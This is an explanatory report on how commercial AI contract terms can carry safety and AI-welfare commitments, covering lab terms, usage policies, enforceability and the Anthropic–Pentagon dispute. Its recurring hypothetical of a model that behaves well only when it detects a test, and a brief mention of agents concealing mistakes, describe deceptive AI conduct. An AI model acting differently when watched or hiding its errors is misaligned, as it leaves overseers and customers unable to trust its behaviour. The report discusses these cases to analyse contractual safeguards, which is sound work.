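# Commercial contract terms as a channel for AI welfare and safety commitments

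## The contracts between AI labs and their customers, and what it takes to be bound

AI labs develop AI models and sell access to them under contract to businesses, public bodies and individuals. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the largest labs. The contract sets out what the customer may do with the model, what the lab may do with the customer's data, how either side can end the agreement, and who pays when something goes wrong. Most of these contracts are standard documents that the lab's lawyers wrote and the customer accepted with a click.

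Many of the clauses deal with safety, here meaning the risk that a model harms people or helps someone else harm them. At least one deals with how customers treat the model itself. If researchers found that a model already on sale was more dangerous than anyone thought, or that it might be capable of suffering, could a contract oblige the lab or the customer to change how they use it? A safety-contingent change is a change in deployment that a contract requires or permits when a stated safety event occurs. If the event concerns the model's possible welfare, the change is welfare-contingent. In both cases, the event is called the trigger.

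AI welfare means the interests an AI system would have if people could benefit or harm it for its own sake. It is uncertain whether any current system has such interests. People who take the idea seriously point out that several scientific theories explain consciousness by how the brain processes information, and a machine might process it in a similar way. Some philosophers think that having goals and acting on them could be enough for interests, even without consciousness. Labs also run models in enormous numbers, so even a small chance of mistreatment might justify modest precautions. Others reject these arguments. They hold that feeling depends on a living body, and that a model talks about its feelings because it learned from text by people who have them. Some also worry that concern for software will draw attention away from people and animals, or make it harder to switch off a dangerous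 system. Two parties can agree to a contract term on model welfare as a precaution without settling the question, even if both doubt that the model has any welfare.

### The documents

A single use of a model can fall under five documents at once. Anthropic's documents are a convenient example because the company publishes an index of them.

- The terms of service are the lab's standard contract, which customers accept without negotiation. Businesses get Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, and individuals get separate consumer terms. A large customer may negotiate an enterprise agreement instead.
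- The usage policy is the lab's list of forbidden and restricted uses. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers weapons, malware and election fraud, and sets extra requirements for uses such as medical advice.
- Service-specific terms add rules for particular products. In Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* there are sections on beta features, on fine-tuning (further training of a model on a customer's own data) and on the lab's most capable models.
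- The data processing agreement governs how a supplier handles personal data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic's version is Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum*.
- The cloud provider's terms apply when the customer reaches the model through a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose Bedrock service offers models from many labs.

Few customers can change these terms. About two years after ChatGPT's launch, Steve Charkoudian and Omer Tene of the law firm Goodwin, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, described three levels of contract: off-the-shelf agreements for individuals and small businesses, enterprise options for larger ones, and negotiated deals for only the largest customers. Better protection typically costs more. Charkoudian and Tene also noted that customers had begun to attach "AI addenda" to their contracts with suppliers, sometimes long after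 signing. A new safety or welfare term would probably fit most naturally in such an addendum.

### From lab to end user

A hypothetical software firm sells landlords a tool for ranking rental applications. The tool runs on Anthropic's model Claude, which the firm accesses through Bedrock.

The firm first accepts AWS's Customer Agreement (2026), by clicking a button or by using the service. Under AWS's separate Service Terms, anyone who uses another company's model on Bedrock also agrees to that model's terms. AWS's list of those terms, *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, names Anthropic as the seller of Claude, so the firm enters a contract with Anthropic when it first uses Claude, even though AWS sends the invoice. The seller varies by model. AWS itself sells the Qwen models, which Alibaba developed, so a customer who wanted a promise from the seller of Qwen would need to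 ask AWS.

The firm now has duties to Anthropic, some of which concern people Anthropic will never deal with. Anthropic treats ranking rental applications as a high-risk use, so a qualified person must review the ranking before anyone acts on it, and the applicant must be told that AI was involved. In practice the landlord has to do both, but the landlord's contract is with the software firm, and the landlord may never have heard of the *Usage Policy*.

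The firm has to close that gap itself. Anthropic allows the customer "and its Users" to use the service only in compliance with its terms. AWS holds the firm responsible for its end users and requires it to suspend any it finds breaking the rules. A sensible firm therefore copies the review requirement into its own contract with landlords. A clause that makes a customer impose the same terms on its own users or suppliers is called a flow-down clause. Anthropic's standard terms include some requirements of this kind. For example, the customer must warn users that factual statements in the model's output may be false. Anthropic leaves customers to pass on the remaining terms for their own protection.

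### What makes a promise binding

Anthropic chooses Irish law for business customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and California law for everyone else. Both are common-law systems, so the same basic ideas apply, though the details differ.

A contract requires one side to offer terms and the other to accept them, by words or by conduct. An engineer with authority to act for a company can accept a lab's terms by sending the first prompt. OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS all count use of their services as agreement. Courts may still ask whether the customer had fair notice of the terms.

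A contract also needs consideration, meaning that each side gives something in exchange for what it gets. If a lab announces on its blog that it will never delete an old model, nobody has given anything in exchange for that promise, so ordinarily nobody can sue on it as a contract. If the lab puts the same promise into an agreement that a customer pays for, the payment is consideration. The customer needn't benefit personally. A customer could pay a lab to treat a model well, whatever the model's legal status, just as people pay florists to deliver flowers to someone else. But the customer can't rely on an illusory promise, one that leaves the lab free not to perform.

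Then comes the wording, and here readers of contracts most often go wrong. A clause can create a duty, a condition or a discretion.

A duty is something a party must do, and failing to do it is a breach. For example, Anthropic may end a commercial customer's contract for convenience, but it must give 30 days' notice. If it cuts the customer off sooner without another ground in the contract, the customer has a claim.

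A condition is something that must be true before a right or duty takes effect. A party that fails to meet it may lose a benefit without being in breach. When AWS launched Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock in June 2026, it required customers to switch on a data-sharing setting before they could use the model. A customer who left the setting off couldn't use Fable 5, but broke no promise. The same conduct can be both a duty and a condition. Anthropic's customers must follow the *Usage Policy*, and Anthropic hands over its rights in the model's output "subject to" their compliance.

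A discretion is a choice that the contract leaves to one party, usually signalled by the word "may". In its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Anthropic reserves the right to change, suspend or discontinue the service without notice. Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of (Ab)Use*, found the same right in the terms of all six consumer AI services they read. Californian courts expect a party to use its discretion in good faith, but this seldom turns the discretion into an obligation.

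To see how much hangs on this, imagine that a lab discovers its model behaves well only when it detects a test. These three invented clauses all mention the discovery:

- "On such a finding, the lab shall withdraw the model within ten days."
- "The customer may use the model for medical triage only while no such finding stands."
- "On such a finding, the lab may withdraw the model."

Only the first clause lets a customer complain if the lab does nothing. Under the second, the customer loses its permission for triage, but the lab can keep selling the model to everyone else. The third gives the lab a freedom without assuring the customer of anything.

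### Which documents count

The contract consists of several documents, so a drafter also needs to know which ones belong to it and which one prevails if they conflict.

Incorporation by reference makes one document part of another by naming it. Anthropic's commercial terms incorporate its *Usage Policy* this way, and the policy prohibits "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior toward our models". A bank that signs up for Claude to summarize loan files has therefore contractually agreed, perhaps without realizing it, not to subject Claude to such behavior.

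An order of precedence decides which document prevails when two conflict. Anthropic gives its service-specific terms priority over the commercial terms for the services they cover. It also ranks the data processing addendum above the main agreement, and the European Union's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad above both. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) likewise prevail over the customer's main agreement. According to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, a summary on OpenAI's community forum, the full ranking from highest to lowest is the order form, the service-specific terms, the agreement, and OpenAI's policies. A customer who wins a safety promise would do best to have it in the order form, because a conflicting term in any higher document would override the same promise in a policy.

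Some business customers had obtained "zero data retention", a commitment that the lab would not store their prompts or the model's answers. Under Anthropic's current terms, its right to retain and review data overrides any such commitment for models it designates as "Covered Models". A customer could try to dispute this, because Anthropic describes these terms as a supplement to the data processing addendum, which ranks above the agreement it belongs to.

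Finally, a merger clause makes the written documents the whole agreement. Anthropic's clause lists those documents and provides that they replace all other understandings about the service. Suppose a salesperson emails a hospital that the lab "would obviously pull" any model that failed a safety test. The hospital will struggle to enforce that email as a term of the contract, although a deliberate lie might support a claim for fraud. A lab's published safety framework is hard to enforce for the same reason, unless one of the contract documents incorporates it.

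The clause in the AWS agreement goes further and excludes terms related to a customer's requests for proposals and questionnaires. Large organizations often send suppliers long questionnaires before they buy, and these could include questions about safety testing or model welfare. Under wording like this, the supplier's answers would give the customer information but would not be binding.

### Four cases, and the difference between "may" and "must"

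Whether contracts can carry safety and AI welfare commitments is four separate questions, because the lab or the customer could owe the duty, and its purpose could be safety or welfare.

| Who owes the duty | For safety | For AI welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Have a qualified person review a ranking of rental applicants | Refrain from sustained and needless cruelty toward the model |
| Lab | Tell the customer about any problem affecting the system's safety | Stop offering the model for a task that appears to distress it |

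Anthropic's *Usage Policy* already imposes both customer duties, but classing the cruelty ban as a welfare duty is a guess, because the policy gives no reason for the ban and places it in a list that mostly concerns harm to people. Customers ask for the lab's safety duty in AI addenda, according to the IAPP article. The lab's welfare duty is invented, and nothing like it appears in Anthropic's commercial terms or usage policy.

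The bottom row is harder to fill because the lab writes the standard documents and has good reason to keep its options open. When a lab does provide for changes for safety reasons, it therefore tends to permit them rather than require them.

Covered Models are the clearest example. According to its help page *Covered Models*, Anthropic "may designate" a model as covered once its capabilities cross a threshold that warrants extra safeguards. It designated Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Prompts and answers then had to be kept for at least 30 days, on every cloud platform, so that Anthropic could look for misuse that shows up only across many requests. InfoQ (2026) noted that Bedrock customers' data had stayed inside AWS with every earlier model, and that this guarantee had helped Bedrock pass many companies' legal and security reviews.

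In September, after large customers complained, Anthropic announced a system that would let eligible ones keep the monitoring data in their own cloud (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*). Monitoring would continue. In the meantime, Anthropic offered some customers a temporary return to zero data retention, which it may modify or withdraw.

Within three months, Anthropic tightened a safety measure and then began to loosen it, and the word "may" allowed both. Customers had agreed to accept retention, but Anthropic had not promised anyone that it would retain anything. The loosening may well have been sensible, since the monitoring continued. But a customer who had valued the stricter rule, perhaps because it feared what other customers might do with the model, would have had no contractual ground to object. To provide one, the clause would have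 to specify which capabilities count as the trigger and replace "may" with "must".

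## What current AI contracts require of each side

A quick way to audit an AI contract is to pick a safety event and check what the contract would then require of each side. Suppose again that a lab discovers its model behaves well only when it detects a test. The auditor would check the lab's rights, including whether it may suspend customers, withdraw or alter the model, or change the safeguards around it, and how much notice it owes in each case. The lab's duties are usually quicker to find. Labs mostly mark them with "will" or "must", so a search for those words with the lab as the subject yields a short list.

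Anthropic's commercial terms and OpenAI's Services Agreement are good contracts to practice on, because both cover business customers and neither is very long. OpenAI's agreement has two recent versions. One took effect on May 31, 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement*, and the other on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that archives companies' terms. The OpenAI clauses discussed here come from the 2025 version. Extracts in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI business terms* show that the 2026 version keeps the customer's right to leave when the service gets materially worse, but a customer who signed that version should check the other entries against its own copy.

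| What the lab wants to do | Notice from Anthropic | Notice from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend a customer | Reasonable efforts to notify, with no set period | Reasonable efforts to notify first, unless the case is too urgent |
| End the contract without a reason | 30 days | No such right |
| Change the contract | 30 days, or none if the law has changed | 30 days if OpenAI judges the effect material, otherwise none |
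| Raise list prices | At most 30 days | 14 days |
| Retire a model | No set period | No set period, but customers may leave if the service gets materially worse |
| Weaken a safeguard | No set period | No set period |

### Suspending customers and withdrawing models

Suspension is Anthropic's fastest tool. It may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that someone is attacking the service or putting it at risk, that the customer or its users are breaking the rules, or that the law forbids it to continue. It may also do so if serving the customer would become materially more expensive, or if one of its own suppliers stops serving it. The imagined discovery doesn't fit any of these grounds well, since it concerns a risk that the service poses to everyone else and the clause only covers risks to the service.

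OpenAI has broader power to suspend customers. It may do so to prevent a "Security Emergency", which it defines as any use that could reasonably lead to a security risk, a "credible risk of harm" or legal liability, among other things. A hospital's use of a deceptive model for triage would arguably qualify. In return, OpenAI has to try to keep the suspension narrow and to help the customer get back online. Anthropic's clause covers a "risk to" "the Services", and OpenAI's definition, read literally, may also cover harm to them. Both were almost certainly written with servers in mind, but a lab that came to believe a customer was making its model suffer could try to suspend that customer under either.

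Google's rules for its generative AI services include a harsher penalty. As ConductAtlas quotes them, Google may end a person's access for breaking its policies and, for severe or repeated violations, close their whole Google Account. Someone who misuses a chatbot could therefore lose their email. These rules apply to users of Gemini, Google's own model. A business that buys Gemini through Google Cloud signs separate terms and should check the same points in those.

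Anthropic hardly needs a suspension right to withdraw a model from everyone. It sells its services "as available" and doesn't promise to keep offering any particular model, so it can drop one without suspending any accounts.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI sets a notice period for retiring a model in its contract. Labs usually announce retirement dates in their developer documentation. Those dates might bind OpenAI, because it warrants that its services will materially match its documentation, which it defines to include whatever it makes public. If OpenAI published a retirement date and then shut the model down three months early, a customer could argue that the service no longer matched the documentation. Anthropic gives no such warranty, so its customers would need the date in the contract to hold it to that date.

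The 30 days' notice that Anthropic must give before ending a contract also offers limited protection, because the standard terms don't guarantee any amount of capacity. According to AI Hackers, an anonymous website, Anthropic cut nearly all the capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, a maker of coding software, in June 2025 with less than a week's notice. Windsurf had to let its users bring their own access to Claude. Windsurf may have had a negotiated contract, but the standard terms would have given it little basis for a complaint.

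The right notice period depends on why a model is being withdrawn. A hospital wants months of warning so it can test the replacement, but if the model is dangerous, a delay that long keeps the public at risk. A single notice period can't suit both cases. The obvious fix is a long period for ordinary retirement and a much shorter one when a safety event triggers the withdrawal.

### Changing the safeguards

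Labs use safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests and training that teaches models to refuse them. OpenAI gives 14 days' notice of a price increase, but nothing in either contract would stop a lab from loosening a filter without notice.

OpenAI's customers have the right to leave after an update, but only if it "materially reduces" what the service can do. If OpenAI tightened its safeguards and the model began to refuse ordinary medical questions, a clinic could leave on the grounds that the service had lost functionality. The clinic would have a harder time showing a reduction if OpenAI removed the safeguards, because the model would then answer more questions. It could argue that a filter is itself a function, especially if the documentation describes it. A clause written with safety in mind would let customers leave when an update weakens the safeguards, or when it materially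 reduces either safeguards or functionality.

The customer has five business days after OpenAI's notice to decide whether to leave, and must then give 30 days' notice of its own. Leaving may also be expensive. Many large customers commit to a minimum spend, and under OpenAI's agreement any unpaid part of it falls due immediately on termination, unless the customer terminates "for cause". The agreement doesn't make clear whether leaving over a downgrade counts as cause. OpenAI expressly promises to refund prepaid amounts when it ends a contract because of an infringement claim, but makes no such promise to customers who leave after a downgrade, which suggests that they should expect to pay.

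Updates to the contract itself raise a similar problem. OpenAI treats continued use as acceptance, and a customer who objects may stop using the service or terminate under the agreement's termination clause. But that clause allows termination only if the other side fails to cure a material breach, becomes insolvent or shuts down. A customer in the middle of a two-year term may therefore be unable to end the contract over an update. Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can end the contract at any time. They can also argue that new usage rules take effect only after 30 days, because Anthropic counts the *Usage Policy* as part of its terms. Anthropic says it emails customers when it changes its terms or the policy.

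### What the lab owes

Anthropic may not train models on its business customers' content. It must keep that content confidential, handle personal data as the data processing addendum requires, and obey the laws that apply to its service. It must also defend paying customers against lawsuits claiming that their authorized use of Claude infringes intellectual property. None of these duties concerns how the model behaves. If Anthropic made the imagined discovery, kept quiet and carried on selling, it would not breach any of them unless a statute required it to act.

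OpenAI's list is similar but adds a promise to comply with a separate document, the Security Measures, which covers the protection of the service against intrusion and similar threats. If OpenAI materially weakens those measures, the customer has five business days to end the agreement. The customer can also ask for independent auditors' reports once a year. If OpenAI breaks its promise, its usual exclusion of indirect losses doesn't apply, but its liability is still capped at twelve months' fees.

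A customer could ask for the same arrangement with a safety document in place of the security one. OpenAI could refuse, but it could hardly call the structure unworkable. Corporate buyers probably have these security terms because they have worried about data breaches for decades and know what to ask for, but few have asked what happens if the model itself proves untrustworthy.

OpenAI has limited its power to change a term when buyers cared enough about it. It promises to defend customers against certain claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, and it may not materially reduce that protection without the customer's written agreement. A safety promise with the same restriction would be worth much more than one OpenAI could revise by posting a new version online.

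### Safety frameworks stay outside

The largest labs publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they intend to add when a model has them. Anthropic does not name its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, among the documents that make up its contract, and OpenAI does not name its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic lists the *Usage Policy*, the policy on supported countries, the service-specific terms, the data processing addendum, the pricing page, and anything else that these terms incorporate. OpenAI incorporates its order forms and its policies on usage, particular services, and sharing and publication. Both lists also omit the voluntary commitments that labs have made to governments.

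A customer could argue that Anthropic's contract indirectly requires it to follow its own safety framework. Anthropic promises to comply with the laws that apply to its service, and a 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If Anthropic ignored its framework, it could therefore breach both the statute and the contract. The argument is plausible, but winning it would gain the customer little, because customers can already leave whenever they like and the terms exclude most damages. Anthropic also warrants that performing the contract won't violate "any of its corporate rules". A customer could argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is such a rule, but an arbitrator would more likely take the phrase to mean the company's charter and bylaws.

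In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, found that the major developers' terms of use already gave no assurances about the quality, reliability or accuracy of their products.

### How typical these terms are

In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) looked at more sellers than Anthropic and OpenAI, examining the standard online terms of 86 generative AI tools. They started from a list of the fifty most visited AI websites and a list of products that a technology law firm's clients wanted to track. Research assistants collected the terms between January and May 2025. At least two assistants reviewed each set, and Newman and Sawicki then resolved any differences.

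The terms of 96.5% of the tools let one side change the contract without the other's agreement, and the terms of 88.4% expressly reserve that power for the provider. Forty-seven of the tools give users no meaningful notice of changes, and some providers only update the "last revised" date at the top of the page. Merger clauses, which exclude promises made outside the contract, appear in the terms of 67.4% of the tools.

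Newman and Sawicki also report that 83.7% of the terms contain a liquidated-damages clause. Liquidated damages normally means a sum the parties agree in advance will be payable on breach, so the injured side doesn't have to prove its loss. Newman and Sawicki also use the term for clauses that cap damages, and all the examples they quote are caps. Adobe Firefly, an image generator, limits users' damages to $100 or three months' payments, whichever is greater. Flat caps ranged from $50 to $500. These caps protect the provider, because a user with a large loss can recover very little of it.

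Together, these clauses weaken a company's promises more than any of them does alone. Suppose a company's website promises to switch off any model that fails an independent safety test. A merger clause would probably keep that promise out of the contract. Even if the promise became part of the contract, the company could usually delete it, though some courts resist such changes. A user who sued before then might win only $100.

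Newman and Sawicki studied the standard online terms of 86 tools, and negotiated enterprise agreements may differ. They left out cloud platforms such as Amazon's and Google's, as well as several products, such as IBM Watson, whose sellers rely heavily on private documents. A large bank or government agency can get better terms than the standard ones.

For example, an older set of terms that OpenAI offered to US government buyers fixed OpenAI's policies as they stood when the contract took effect. Later material updates applied only if the customer agreed to them, though using a new service counted as agreement. The 2025 version of OpenAI's standard agreement is similar for customers who sign an order form with the company instead of ordering through a web page, because most updates don't affect an order form that both sides have signed.

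That stability can delay safety changes. If OpenAI found that its model gave pharmacists dangerous advice and banned that use the next day, a pharmacy chain with a signed order form could continue under the old policy until it renewed, unless OpenAI used its right to suspend. A customer who negotiates such a freeze should therefore allow changes that respond to a safety event, and the lab has good reason to insist on this exception.

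### What the customer owes

Current AI contracts place many more duties on the customer than on the lab. Many of these duties come from usage policies, which OpenAI describes as one part of a wider system of safeguards. A lab can put almost any rule in its usage policy, and Anthropic's bans cruelty toward its models.

Some of the newest duties concern agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. Under the service terms that OpenAI updated on November 13, 2026, customers must provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", set clear instructions and limits, and review what the agent does. A hospital whose agent orders drugs therefore needs to do more than a florist whose agent answers emails.

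A standard like "appropriate" can tighten in response to new safety evidence without an amendment. If researchers showed next year that agents often conceal their mistakes, oversight that had been appropriate before would presumably no longer be enough, even if no clause tied the customer's duty to such findings. But because the standard is vague, the hospital won't know exactly when its duty has grown, and it may find out only in a dispute.

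OpenAI also agrees to defend business customers against claims that the model's output infringes intellectual property, but the protection lapses if the customer disabled, ignored or failed to use the relevant filtering or safety features. This clause doesn't oblige customers to use those features, but customers who switch off the filter bear the legal risk themselves. A lab could attach the same kind of incentive to other safety measures without having to police its customers.

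Anthropic relies more on information requests and financial liability. Its customers must answer reasonable requests for information about who they are and how they use the service, but they get no matching right to question Anthropic about the model. They must also cover certain claims against Anthropic. If a landlord using the software firm's Claude-based ranking of rental applicants skipped the required human review, and a rejected applicant sued Anthropic, the firm would normally have to defend Anthropic and pay any judgment. The cap on liability doesn't apply to this obligation. This exposure gives the firm a strong reason to make sure its landlords follow the rules.

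The two sides' duties on safeguards are also unequal. OpenAI's customers may not bypass "any protective measures or safety mitigations", but OpenAI makes no general promise to keep those measures in place. The ban has no exception for customers testing whether the safeguards work. A bank that hires testers to attack its own deployment may be in breach, so it should get written permission first. Those testers could be the people most likely to find the evidence that a safety trigger depends on.

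### Passing the rules down

Labs' flow-down clauses vary in strength. OpenAI requires customers who use its synthetic voice feature to disclose that the speech is AI-generated and to impose the same rule on their own end users. More often, the lab only holds the customer responsible for the result. xAI, which makes the Grok models, lets business customers build its models into their own products but holds those customers responsible for every end user, and states that it has no direct contract with those users.

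Software companies respond by including the lab's terms in their own contracts. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* reproduces a clause from three software agreements in which the buyer agrees to be bound by "the most current version" of Anthropic's commercial terms. The buyer's duties therefore change whenever Anthropic revises those terms, even though the buyer has dealt only with the software company. The clause doesn't require anyone to notify the buyer of changes.

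End users probably don't notice the terms. Newman and Sawicki cite an earlier study in which only 0.2% of internet users clicked through to them. A rule that depends on a landlord's assistant knowing about it has to appear in the product, for example as a screen that withholds the ranking until someone confirms that they have reviewed it.

A change that depends on a safety finding is harder to pass down the chain of contracts than an ordinary rule. Suppose the lab tells the software firm to stop ranking applicants until a flaw is fixed. If the firm has promised its landlords a year of uninterrupted service, it must break one contract or the other. Copying the usage policy into the landlords' contract won't solve this by itself. The firm also needs the right, agreed before the flaw turns up, to suspend its service when the lab requires it.

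### Enforcing the rules in court

In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) doubt that labs could enforce many of these restrictions in court. When they wrote, users were regularly breaking the terms, yet no model maker had sought damages or an injunction to enforce them. They suspect that the labs had good reason not to.

Copyright would give labs stronger protection than contract, because a copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, including people who never agreed to any terms. A license grants that permission on conditions, but labs may have little to copyright. They generally disclaim any rights in what their models produce, and Henderson and Lemley think they probably couldn't claim those rights under current US law. The model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, may count as purely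 functional, which would also leave them outside copyright. Most of the training data belongs to other people. A license may therefore grant permission that users don't need. Henderson and Lemley compare this to a dictionary publisher trying to control how readers use the words.

A contract claim doesn't require ownership, but it binds only people who agreed to the contract. If one company downloads a model under a license and posts a copy without the license, whoever takes that copy has promised the lab nothing. Federal copyright law also preempts, or displaces, state-law claims that would in effect create a second copyright. Contract law in the US is mostly state law, so a court might refuse to enforce a promise not to reuse output that copyright doesn't protect. Courts in different parts of the country disagree about how far preemption extends. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building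 competing models to fare worst, and rules on responsible use somewhat better. They see little help for the labs in federal laws against hacking and against breaking digital locks.

How much of this applies to a safety or welfare term depends on where the model runs. A customer who agrees to pause a medical tool after a safety finding is making a promise about its own conduct in exchange for access to the lab's computers. That promise doesn't depend on anyone owning the weights, and it bears little resemblance to a substitute copyright. A negotiated term like this is a much better candidate for enforcement than the click-through restrictions that Henderson and Lemley mostly have in mind.

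Contract terms are harder to enforce when customers can download a model's weights. Meta, for example, released Llama 2 with a policy that forbids certain high-risk uses, and cited that policy when a US agency asked about the risks of open models. Once the weights are on someone else's machine, the lab can't switch them off, and no technique reliably stops the new holder from training the safeguards away.

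A lab could at least include a recall term in a weight license. OpenAI already has one for software that customers install on their own systems. The license ends on written notice, and the customer must then delete every copy. An honest company would probably comply, but the lab would have no easy way to check, and its claim against anyone who later obtained the weights would face all the problems above.

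Regulators have nevertheless relied on such licenses. Henderson and Lemley point out that California's AI Transparency Act requires certain responsible-use terms to accompany models, and that the US agency that consulted Meta considered having the government approve model licenses before release. Henderson and Lemley would prefer that legislatures ban harmful uses directly. They don't regret that many private restrictions may fail, because these restrictions can also deter honest research and shut out competitors. They accept that labs would lose some of their few tools against misuse.

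### Enforcing them without a court

A lab that runs its model on its own servers seldom needs to go to court to enforce its terms, because it can ban accounts itself. According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025. Users filed 52,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans.

Henderson and Lemley mention account suspensions only as an exception to the general lack of enforcement, but for hosted models, suspension now looks like the main way to enforce terms. The total of 1.45 million bans doesn't separate businesses from individuals, or dangerous uses from breaches such as logging in from an unsupported country. Many of the accounts may have been disposable, and a person who loses one can often open another, so the total doesn't measure how much harm the bans prevented.

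The contract can still protect a lab even if the lab would never win damages under it. If a lab cut off a paying customer without a right to do so, the customer could sue for breach, but under its suspension clause Anthropic accepts no liability for the customer's losses. According to AI Hackers, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude in August 2025 under its restrictions on competitors. Henderson and Lemley consider these restrictions the hardest to enforce in court, but Anthropic didn't have to go to court to use them.

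However, a lab can suspend a customer only for breaches it knows about. When customers use Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, Anthropic ordinarily has no technical access to their prompts or the model's answers, except for Covered Models, whose data it may keep and review. A customer using any other model on those platforms could ignore the usage policy for months before Anthropic heard about it. Suspension also works best on customers who need the lab more than it needs them. It is a much weaker threat against a buyer as powerful as the Pentagon, which fell out with Anthropic over usage restrictions.

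## When a government customer sets the terms

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (now also called the Department of War) awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two sides then failed to agree on two limits in Anthropic's usage policy, and by March 2026 the department had declared the company a risk to national security.

The undisputed facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The department used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Those companies had accepted a special usage policy that was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its targets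 without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either ban. It couldn't see the department's prompts, or alter or switch off a model once the department had installed it. Claude Gov scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

### "Any lawful use"

In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, one of the department's platforms. The department wanted to replace every restriction with a term letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every department contract for AI services.

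A clause like this leaves little room for changes based on safety findings. If a lab discovers that its model behaves well only when it detects a test, that discovery doesn't make it illegal to use the model to choose targets. The customer could keep using it until the law changed or the lab exercised some other right it had kept in the contract.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the bans to the department by saying that Claude couldn't yet be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare and that lawmakers had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The concern about reliability weakens as models improve, so a drafter could make the autonomous warfare ban lapse once a model passes an agreed test, but the concern about surveillance remains because better models are also better at surveillance.

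On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If the company refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without its limits on use. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too risky to use and the second implied that it was essential to the military.

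Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and said they were "very close here".

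### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the department had relied on two statutes.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in August. The statute in her case concerns the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage a national security system. She held that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by insisting stubbornly on its contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public, which the First Amendment forbids. But she stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

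The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, reached the opposite result by two votes to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute in that case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, that these had stopped some tasks for government users, and that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority also rejected the First Amendment claim, reasoning that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

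The incidents look fairly minor in the California record. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals in 2025 because it was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix this. An Anthropic executive had questioned the military operation in a conversation with a contractor, but Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

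The Washington ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). In late November, Morse thought the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings favoring the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Anthropic entered December with one ruling for it and one against, and either could still change.

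The department refused to keep buying under the two limits, which no contract wording could have prevented, and then used its other powers against the seller. It didn't claim that it could agree to the limits and then ignore them, and neither case was about whether they were valid.

Those powers made the limits very expensive to keep, and a smaller lab would probably have given in. More than a hundred enterprise customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's measures, and the company estimated that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the measures stayed in place. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

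Technical safeguards help enforce a contract's use limits, but the majority in the Washington ruling treated the restrictions built into Claude as part of the risk. A lab selling to a government should probably list its model's restrictions in the contract and promise notice before changing them. That would make it harder for the customer to describe a refusal as tampering.

### Who decides what the military may do with a model

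Anthropic's basic claim was that a supplier may decline to sell for uses it considers unsafe or wrong. Such limits aren't unusual; Pfizer, for example, restricts sales of certain drugs to keep them out of executions. Amodei had also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. Lin wrote in March that if officials were worried about the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026).

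The opposing argument is that people accountable to voters should decide how a country fights, within the law, and that a vendor's terms shouldn't restrict them further. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in Washington. Its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but he objects to a company that embeds itself in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

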